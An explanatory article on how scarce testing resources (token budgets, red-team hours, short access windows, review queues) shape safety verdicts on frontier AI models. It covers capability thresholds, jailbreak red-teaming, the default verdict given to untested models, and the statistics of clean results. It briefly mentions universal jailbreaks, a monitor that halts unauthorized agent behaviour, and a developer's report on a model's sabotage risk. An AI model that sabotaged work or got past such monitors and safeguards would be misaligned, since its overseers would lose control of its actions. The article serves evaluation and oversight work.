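# How limited testing capacity affects whether AI models pass safety evaluations

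## What a safety pass means and how limited capacity can decide it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and many have published promises about what they will do with the results. In a scaling commitment, the developer promises to make further training or release depend on test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the next level up, "Critical", the commitment also covers the model's development. Anthropic's first policy included a pledge to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had such a document,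 more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

These documents rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it by either finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or planning and carrying out novel attacks on such targets when given only a high-level goal.

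A model can cross a capability threshold and still be released. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two stages. Developers first assess capability, and for models over the threshold they then apply safeguards, test them, and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety pass is a verdict that a model or safeguard is acceptable, and the pass rate is the share of models, safeguards or cases that receive one. OpenAI's model Astra went through both stages. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, so Astra received a safety pass. A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not receive one that month. OpenAI held it back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

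### Three kinds of test

Verdicts like these rest on three sorts of work, and each draws on a different scarce supply.

In a capability test, evaluators give the model tasks and count how many it completes. The model usually works as an agent, writing code, running commands, reading the output and trying again. The main resource this uses is computing power, which evaluators count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Testing also requires skilled people, partly for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI tested Astra with automated benchmarks and also had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Because Astra might have seen the public benchmark's answers in training, the company built a second benchmark from 20 serious browser-engine flaws disclosed more recently.

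A red team is a group of people, increasingly helped by software, who try to get a protected model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and the most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to answer most requests its safeguards should block. The limited resource in red-teaming is hours of skilled effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers that guard against such attacks, reports more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak against the strongest system. Automation is easing this limit somewhat. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* in October 2026 that it had reached its goal of having an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public reward programme together.

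Once a model is in use, software flags worrying conversations and people decide what to do about them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company's systems detect users who plan to hurt others, the conversations go to "a small team" that can ban accounts. Only "a limited subset of cases" gets a more thorough investigation, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Here the reviewers are judging a conversation or an account rather than a model, and their attention is the limited resource.

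In all three, capacity means the fixed supply of compute, staff hours, review places or calendar time available for testing. Every test has some limit, and many limits are harmless. Capacity is binding when having more of it would change what evaluators test or what they conclude. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, includes examples of both harmless and binding limits. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving well inside its usual token budget, so extra compute would have changed nothing. On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, so a smaller budget would have been binding.

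Outside evaluators say that limited time and access often constrain their work. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some describe getting days with a model before release where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. These are testers' own accounts, with no count of how many evaluations suffered, but more capacity would change the work under the conditions they describe.

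### Threshold rules and quota rules

Under a threshold rule, evaluators judge each case against a fixed standard, as in a driving test, where a candidate's result does not depend on who else took the test. Under a quota rule, a fixed number of cases get a given result, so each verdict depends on the other cases. A scholarship with ten places is a quota, however carefully the committee reads the applications. A rule is a quota rather than a threshold if changing only the other cases could change a case's verdict.

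Scaling commitments are worded as threshold rules. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for example, doesn't mention how many other models are awaiting assessment or how good they are. But models have to be tested before anyone can decide whether they pass, so limited testing capacity can create a quota that isn't written into the policy. A company may set no limit on how many models can pass, but if its red team can test only two, at most two can pass.

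### How capacity changes a verdict

Short capacity acts on verdicts in three ways, which people easily run together because all of them feel like "not enough testing".

In the simplest case, the test stops before a model has had enough budget to succeed. AISI has a simulated network called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 2.5 million, the cap AISI had used in earlier work on shorter tasks, would have recorded a failure for every model. Those failures would be a budget-limited result, meaning they hold only for the amount of testing done, and it would be wrong to treat them as a measure of what the models can do. When a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. Unlike a quota, the cap applies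 to each model separately, so adding or removing other models doesn't change its score.

Sharing a fixed number of places is the only one of these effects that is strictly a quota. If reviewers can investigate only 20 cases a day, whether they investigate a given case can depend on what else came in. It is hard to say how often this happens in AI testing. OpenAI says that its investigators use structured criteria to assess risk, but its "limited subset" could be either a threshold or a quota. It would be a threshold if the team investigates every case that meets a fixed standard, and a quota if it takes the worst few each day. Much of the good evidence on quotas comes from review systems outside AI.

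Limited capacity can also change the standard, when managers adjust their requirements to what their staff can handle. After one round of evaluations finished three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. The change applied to every model and did not alter the threshold for dangerous ability, so the rule remained a threshold rule with less frequent checks.

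A standard becomes a quota when it is repeatedly adjusted to match the caseload. Suppose a classifier scores each conversation from 0 to 1 for signs of danger, and reviewers can read 200 conversations a day. A manager might set the cut-off at 0.9 because that produced about 200 cases a day last month, and keep it there. Staffing influenced the choice of cut-off, but reviewers will still read any conversation that scores 0.92, even if they fall behind on busy days. If the manager instead resets the cut-off every morning so that exactly 200 conversations come through, the software still displays a threshold, but only the number of conversations is fixed, and one that scores 0.92 may be read on a quiet day and skipped on a busy one.

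### Six hundred hours

The arithmetic of sharing is short:

hours per case = total hours / number of cases

If a red team has 600 hours each quarter, it can spend 300 hours on each of two models but only 100 on each of six. The same model would therefore get a third as much testing in the busier quarter. A clean result, meaning that the search found no failure, would then be weaker evidence of safety because the team had less chance to find a flaw. The 1,700 hours of red teaming in *Constitutional Classifiers++* would take this whole team more than eight months.

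The team's manager determines which of the three effects appears in the busy quarter by choosing what to hold fixed. If every model must get some testing, the manager divides the hours evenly and all six searches stop early. If every model tested must get 300 hours, the team can test only two of the six, and the other four wait or go untested. The manager can also lower the standard by changing the written requirement from 300 hours to 100.

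Dividing testing capacity evenly among models makes each model's verdict depend on how many others are being tested, although it isn't strictly a quota because the number of passing places isn't fixed. This happens because the standard is incomplete. "No universal jailbreak found" is worded the same way in both quarters, but it doesn't specify how long testers must search or how skilled they must be. A fixed standard would include both, as in "No universal jailbreak found in 300 hours by a team of this skill."

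The formula also assumes that the team has time to use its full share of hours, which it may not. Five red-teamers working eight-hour days need seven and a half working days to put in 300 hours. If they have the model for only three days, they can put in 120, however large the quarterly pool. The limit is then the testing window, the calendar time evaluators have with a model before a decision, and adding hours to the pool doesn't let them do more testing. The complaints to Axios about access lasting days matter because a company could report a generous number of testing hours and still leave its evaluators too little time to use them.

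### When capacity is a confounder

A testing budget that is the same for every model limits what a result can show, but it does not give one model more scrutiny than another. A confounder is a factor that distorts a comparison by influencing both which cases enter it and the outcome. Testing capacity becomes a confounder when it varies with the model, the developer or the date.

A test result depends on the model's real ability (or the real weakness of its safeguards) and on the amount of testing, and the verdict depends on the result. When every model gets the same amount of testing, that amount cannot explain why one model did better than another.

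A model's release date can affect both the model and how much testing it gets. Developers improve abilities and safeguards over time, and testing windows may have been shrinking, as evaluators report. If red teams find fewer faults in this year's models than in last year's, the cause could be better safeguards, shorter searches or both. Strictly speaking, the confounder is the release date, which distorts the comparison through the testing budget. Calling the budget the confounder is mostly harmless shorthand, because giving every model equal testing removes that distortion. The developer can also be a confounder. A company that grants long access exposes its models to deeper searches than a rival that grants a weekend, and may look worse as a result.

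Developers can also test a model more heavily when they suspect it is dangerous. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards because Astra's early results were so strong. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means that any difference between the number of weaknesses found in Astra's safeguards and the number found in an earlier model's would partly reflect the time spent testing.

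A small token budget can make a model look much less capable than it is. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it at a stated success rate, in this case 80%. For one recent model, the estimate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. Two laboratories testing the same model with these two budgets would have reported a sixfold difference in ability.

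For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research group FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what a reliable jailbreak of each would cost an attacker. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold, and unequal effort by the testers cannot explain the difference. Two of the models withstood every attack, but the testing budget limits that result: the group found no universal jailbreak of either one below an estimated $14,000.

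An equal budget can still mislead if it is too small. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low cap for every model therefore makes the measured gap between old and new models smaller. This is not confounding, because every model had the same allowance, and only a larger budget would fix it.

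### The default verdict

Limited testing capacity may let dangerous models pass or hold safe ones back, depending largely on the default verdict a model gets when testers have not determined whether it is safe.

Suppose every model in the 600-hour example has a flaw that takes exactly 200 hours to find, and a model passes unless the red team finds a flaw. (Real searches depend on luck, but a fixed number keeps the example simple.) In the quarter with two models, each gets 300 hours, so the team finds both flaws and neither model passes. In the quarter with six, each gets 100 hours, so the team finds nothing and all six pass. The pass rate rises from zero to 100%, even though the team is the same and the models are equally flawed.

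Now suppose that all the models are sound, and that each must go through 200 hours of attack without a failure to be approved. If the team divides its 600 hours evenly, two models get 300 hours each and both pass, but six get only 100 each and none pass, so the pass rate falls from 100% to zero. If the team instead tests the six models one at a time for 200 hours each, three pass while three equally sound ones wait. Scarce testing time therefore raises the pass rate when a model passes unless someone finds a fault, and lowers it when a model must earn approval through testing.

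Developers use both defaults, and several moves in 2026 were towards requiring approval. On August 7 OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, because it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The fuller assessment, which confirmed the Critical rating, came more than three weeks later. If OpenAI had treated Astra as below Critical until proven otherwise, that work could have continued in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from graded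 attempts. Governments can impose an approval default too. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that the government had asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Under such an arrangement, fewer customers have access if the approver is slow.

Two checks on the same product can have different defaults. A conversation waiting for one of OpenAI's human reviewers has in effect passed for now, unless software has already acted on the account, so a backlog leaves suspect accounts open. But when the company's monitor for unauthorized behaviour interrupts an Astra task running through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

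The burden of proof can also differ between the two stages of a scaling commitment, which are deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and showing that the resulting risk is contained. Anthropic's current policy recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This puts a demanding burden on the developer, but only after someone has concluded that the model is over the threshold. If the company assumes a model is below the threshold until a test shows otherwise, limited capability testing can miss the crossing, and the developer never has to make the argument. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this difficulty in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments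 than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that not everything depended on that judgment.

A default that requires approval also protects only to the extent that the approver is willing to refuse. If six product teams are waiting and the approver accepts 100 hours of searching without finding a flaw when the rule requires 200, all six models pass, including any flawed ones.

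## Choosing the compute budget for a capability test

Before running a capability test, an evaluator has to decide how many tokens the model may use on each task. This number has no natural value, and it can determine whether a model appears to have crossed a capability threshold. A model given too few tokens fails at tasks it could otherwise complete, while giving it far more than it needs wastes money and testing time.

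### How an agent uses its tokens

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, from reading the instructions to stopping. It uses more tokens than its written record contains, because the model rereads the record before every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (a command and the computer's reply), the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 5 million tokens in total. Under a cap of 2.5 million total tokens, this agent would have to stop after about 70 steps.

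Long trajectories also reach the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Evaluators deal with this through compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and the summary replaces the full record.

Evaluators can use a token budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several independent shorter ones. A long attempt gives the agent room to explore, notice mistakes and recover from them. With 10 million tokens, an evaluator could run one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million. If the task needs at least 3 million tokens of work, only the long attempt can succeed. But if the task depends on having the right idea early, and each short attempt has a 20% chance of having it, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds, called pass@10, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A test description that gives only the total number of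 tokens is therefore incomplete.

### Why the longest tasks fail first

AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each of 289 tasks, and compared that number with the time a skilled human would take. Of these tasks, 78 were its own cybersecurity challenges and 211 were software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities. The relationship is roughly a power law:

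tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a human twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. For each task, AISI used the successful attempt that took the fewest tokens, which was sensible because an average would also have counted tokens that agents wasted. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields.

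Under a fixed token cap, short tasks get all the tokens they need and long ones run out. This distorts a time horizon more than it distorts an average score, because evaluators estimate a time horizon from how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and a low cap itself lowers success on longer tasks.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

In June 2026, AISI researchers published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a broad test of how much these caps matter. It measured how scores on seven benchmarks changed as the token budget grew, using data on 12 models. The main experiment covered six of them, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks of command-line work, software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For cybersecurity, the paper reused results that AISI had already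 collected for ten models on a suite of 71 separate hacking challenges and for five models on the simulated network "The Last Ones".

The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per trajectory on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, to 100 million on The Last Ones. The cap for the hacking challenges was 50 million. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition. The agent software was deliberately simple. It used compaction for long runs and let models submit many answers in one trajectory.

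The main experiment compared two feedback conditions. In one, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right, and the trajectory ended at the first correct answer. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. The researchers found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success on the mathematics, command-line and medical benchmarks.

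An attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. In the condition without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or the last answer counted. Accepting any correct submission is generous scoring that suits hacking better than medical advice, because an attacker can try an exploit and see whether it works, while a patient can't safely try ten answers.

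For every trajectory, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. The success rate at a smaller budget is the share of trajectories that had succeeded by that point, and calculating it for every budget gives a capability curve. The table shows the average gains between the largest budget in common use and their own cap. The last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in budget.

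| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
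| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows why the last column matters. Its score rose by only 1.3 points, but its budget rose by only about a third. Relative to that increase, its scores were climbing almost as fast as those on FrontierMath. AISI could report a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks from the same line of work because it chose 1 million tokens as its starting point and measured up to 10 million. All these gains are averages, and the results behind them varied widely. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the reported spread was nearly as large as the gain.

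To decide whether a curve was still rising, the researchers looked at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. All six models tested on TerminalBench and all ten tested on the hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the token limit. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving. The other two, the oldest and the newest, had plateaued, probably because the oldest got stuck early and the newest had already completed most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models plateaued first, while later ones mostly kept improving. Most models plateaued on Humanity's Last Exam, but only well beyond the usual budget. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model plateaued within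 the usual 16,000 tokens.

A curve can be labelled "still rising" on very little evidence. The threshold of one point per tenfold increase in budget is about 0.3 points per doubling, so on a benchmark with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes in 500 attempts are enough. On FrontierMath, which had 12 tasks in this study, one late success in 60 attempts is enough. The slope is more informative than the label, and on TerminalBench it was steep.

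Newer models gained more from large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks analysed this way, but this efficiency was a less consistent source of improvement. Although newer models improved on average, AISI reports that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

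The way evaluators divided the tokens also mattered. At the full cap on Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget across ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same split raised it only from about 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Splitting helps only once each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. It began to help at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and more than 20 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

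Readers of published scores usually can't tell what budget produced them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 earlier sources that reported how these benchmarks were run, including research papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. Of these, 42 (69%) stated no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no cap on steps. The 42 include two of AISI's own reports from 2024. Most of the sources report general benchmark results, so the 69% isn't an estimate for formal safety assessments. A reader who finds a low score in one of these sources often can't know whether the model was incapable or ran out of tokens.

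### Two verdicts on an eight-hour threshold

The case for large budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. In the tests for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI allowed models 50 million tokens per attempt and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 steps, both far more than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, and success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to ignore this effect, because many earlier models lost track of long tasks and stopped improving early.

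Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task made AISI's frontier trend about 60% steeper and also lengthened the time horizons. For the most capable models at the time, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger one.

Suppose a scaling commitment set a capability threshold at an 80% time horizon of eight hours on cybersecurity tasks. An evaluator who capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens would report two hours and conclude that the model was well below the threshold, while one with a cap of 50 million would report 14 hours and conclude that it was well above. If the horizon follows a straight line between these two estimates on logarithmic scales, it reaches eight hours at about 21 million tokens. A laboratory that raised its cap to 10 million to be cautious would therefore report about five hours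 and still conclude that the model was below the threshold.

The test result that should count depends on how much an attacker could spend. In the March tests, an attempt under the AISI cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Almost anyone in a position to misuse the model could afford that, so for this threshold the developer should act on the result at 50 million tokens.

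The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the verdict. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in the suite would take a human 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task the institute had tested. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and few humans had been timed on them. AISI said it had kept the 2.5 million cap for tracking progress because, without it, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon.

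Those six long tasks are better evidence for an eight-hour threshold than either fitted number. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. These results are hard to reconcile with a frontier estimate of two hours, and AISI says they leave the upper end of its estimates for both models very uncertain. Six tasks are limited evidence for a decision, but an evaluator who looked only at the fitted horizon would have missed these results.

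The safety research firm Lyptus Research also found that a model's estimated horizon depends on its token budget. It estimated a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so its estimates aren't directly comparable with AISI's, but its two estimates also fall on opposite sides of an eight-hour threshold.

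The time-horizon scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range longer tasks were harder, as expected. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with only a small improvement. If cybersecurity tasks behave similarly, a ten-minute threshold would be a poor choice, because a slight change in the model or the compute budget could move the result across it. An eight-hour threshold avoids that problem but has fewer tasks to support it.

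### When more tokens change little

Larger budgets don't always reveal more ability, and HealthBench is the clearest example in the study by McFadyen and colleagues. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Like HealthBench, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of questions that models answer without tools, yet its scores rose by about 8 points even without feedback.

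The flat HealthBench curve also applies only to longer attempts. Splitting the budget into ten attempts and counting the best answer raised the share of cases meeting the passing threshold from 50% to 78%. A user would still have to recognise the best answer, so this gain matters more for users with medical training.

A larger token budget may not help even a model that often runs out of tokens. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government testers from several countries ran two unnamed open-source models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks. One of them, Model E, used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the budget to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. The transcripts suggest that Model E was using its tokens to repeat a plan that had already failed, because consecutive steps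 of its reasoning were nearly identical in more than half of its runs across the whole exercise.

Doubling the budget only once could miss slow growth. But Seah and colleagues also used the recorded runs to simulate smaller budgets, and both models had mostly stopped improving before the budget reached 1 million tokens. This makes the plateau fairly convincing, at least for Model E.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a July study of security agents that included later models, found that success on Cybench rose with both spending and tokens. If one model plateaus on a benchmark, an evaluator can't assume that the next model will too, or that the plateau will appear on other benchmarks. On a test of defensive security work, the same study found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models. Heavy token use is therefore a poor guide to which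 model is best, but this comparison doesn't show whether any of the models would have improved with more tokens.

Evaluators could check whether a token budget affected their conclusion by repeating the runs that exhausted it and letting them go over budget, as *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) did. The researchers asked agents to turn their own ability at a task into a cheap, reusable tool, and gave each run 5 million tokens. Of 60 runs, 21 ended because the tokens ran out. In the original results, 48 of the 60 tools performed clearly worse than the model working directly. After the researchers repeated the 21 runs, the number was 47, so the cap had harmed some individual runs without changing the conclusion.

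### Ways of setting the budget

The simplest choice is a single cap for every task. This takes few resources and makes results comparable over time, which is why AISI kept its 2.5 million limit for tracking trends. In a July note on ways of measuring AI ability, METR (2026) describes a score at fixed spending as the usual practice and considers it adequate when scores level off early. The measure becomes less useful when scores keep rising, a problem that METR says critics including Noam Brown have raised.

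If many failed attempts end at the token cap, the cap may be too low. Model E shows that this can be a false alarm, so an evaluator should rerun the capped failures with more tokens, as *Agent in a Bottle* did. This takes only modest extra compute, because successes and attempts that ended for other reasons don't need repeating. If some of the reruns succeed, the original cap was limiting the model's performance, although a few successes might come from luck on a second try. Rerunning some of the failures at the old cap as well would show how many.

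A spending cap can also grow with the length of the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons AI runs are getting more expensive: models are completing longer tasks, and they may also be using more compute relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* examines the second possibility with METR's data and reports that time horizons kept doubling about every three months even when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost. At a wage of $150 an hour, this cap would allow about $37 for an eight-hour task and 78 cents for a ten-minute one.

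This is compatible with AISI's finding that caps slow the measured trend. AISI used the same cap for every task, so long tasks reached it first, while a cap tied to human cost gives long tasks more. Evaluators who need to save money would therefore probably lose less measured ability by setting each task's cap in proportion to its human time. They should check whether capped failures still cluster among the longest tasks, which would be a sign that this approach isn't working.

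Reporting results at several caps takes little more work than reporting only the largest. An evaluator can run every attempt with a cap of 50 million tokens, record the token count at each success, and use the same data to calculate results at 2.5 million and 10 million. METR points out that an agent told it has a small budget may work differently from one told it can continue for a long time, so the early part of a long run may not match a short run. A few actual low-budget runs would show whether the difference matters. A more serious problem is a success rate that is still rising steeply at the highest cap, because the evaluator then has only a lower bound on what the model can do. The curve can also look flat because it covers a narrow range of budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* warns against concluding that DeepSeek v4 Pro can't benefit from more compute on Cybench, because its run had a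 low limit.

For a test that will decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the best option in principle is to keep raising the compute budget until the result stops changing. AISI is working on such "minimum informative budgets" and plans to identify them by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its compute increases. However, the amount of compute required is open-ended. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of successes, the next increase always takes as much compute as has been used so far. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR let six models work on one optimisation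 task with a limit of $10,000 in compute.

Many threshold tests would be far cheaper. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, running 71 hacking challenges five times each would cost about $3,550 per model. General agent testing is more expensive, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One public project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, and running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost roughly $320,000. A single pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost up to $2,829. Many academic groups and some public institutes can't afford these sums. They are small for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model, so cost alone would not justify such a company stopping a hacking test at 2.5 million tokens.

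Scores can plateau as the token budget grows even when the model is capable of more, because of time limits, caps on steps or poor context compaction. They can also plateau because the benchmark has run out of hard tasks, in which case more tokens won't help and the benchmark needs replacing. Even when a plateau is genuine, the budget that revealed it may be too small for the model's successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time.

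Irregular has proposed a more economical stopping point, the cap with the lowest cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). For example, 100 attempts might cost $200 at a low cap and produce 2 successes, $600 at a middle cap and produce 12, and $1,200 at a high cap and produce 15. The cost per success falls from $100 to $50 and then rises to $80. The middle cap is the most efficient, and its cost is roughly what a cost-conscious attacker would spend. But stopping there would miss three successes that could be found for an extra $200 each. If any of those three tasks represents a catastrophic attack, $200 would hardly deter an attacker, and the evaluator should have used the higher cap.

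The remaining option is to test at small token budgets and extrapolate to larger ones. This would save the most money, but AISI still lists it as an open question and is developing methods for it. Extrapolation can overestimate or underestimate performance. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving throughout, but at larger budgets each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain, so a straight line through the small-budget runs would have predicted too much improvement. Eventually, starting fresh attempts improved results more than continuing an old one. On The Last Ones, extrapolation could instead underestimate performance. No model completed the network below 30 million tokens, so completion rates from smaller runs could not be used to predict later success. Counting how many of the 32 steps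 each model finished provides a measure of partial progress to extrapolate from.

Testing on fewer tasks is another way to save compute, but it works poorly for agents. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order, but have managed only a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks. The agent method keeps tasks that models have solved 30–70% of the time. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it drops the hardest tasks, which a capability threshold is likely to depend on. Stopping repeated trials early saves compute without dropping those tasks, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool for doing so.

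Anyone who extrapolates should reserve enough money for some full-length runs on the hardest tasks. The forecast has failed if the results of those runs differ greatly from it or put the model on the other side of the threshold. AISI estimated a time horizon of 2 hours from runs at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a larger budget. A forecast from the smaller runs would have had to predict a sevenfold increase to put the model as far above the eight-hour threshold as the larger budget did.

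## Calculating what a clean test result shows

A dangerous model can pass a safety test by luck, even with all the tokens it needs, because its behaviour varies between attempts and testers can run only a limited number of them. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how likely a dangerous model is to produce one, which in simple cases takes one line to calculate.

### From attempts to hours

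Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of a certain kind of prompt. It gets through any one prompt safely with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of no failure in n prompts is

(1 − p)^n

A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has a 37% chance of answering 100 prompts safely. A tester who sees 100 safe answers therefore can't rule out a 1% harm rate.

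Setting the same formula, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives the harm rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. That rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n clean trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of new operations with no complications. For example, a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to about 3%.

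The limit is a poor estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an older statistics paper, warns that using the limit in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. Suppose a company tests one model with 100 prompts and then with 1,000, and sees no failures either time. If it multiplied each limit by a million daily requests, it would forecast 30,000 harmful answers a day from the short test and 3,000 from the long one, even though the model is the same.

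Red teams usually count hours rather than prompts. Suppose they find failures at an average rate of r per hour. Dividing each hour into many short slices, each with a small chance of a discovery, and multiplying the chances that every slice is clean gives the chance of a clean search of H hours:

exp(−rH)

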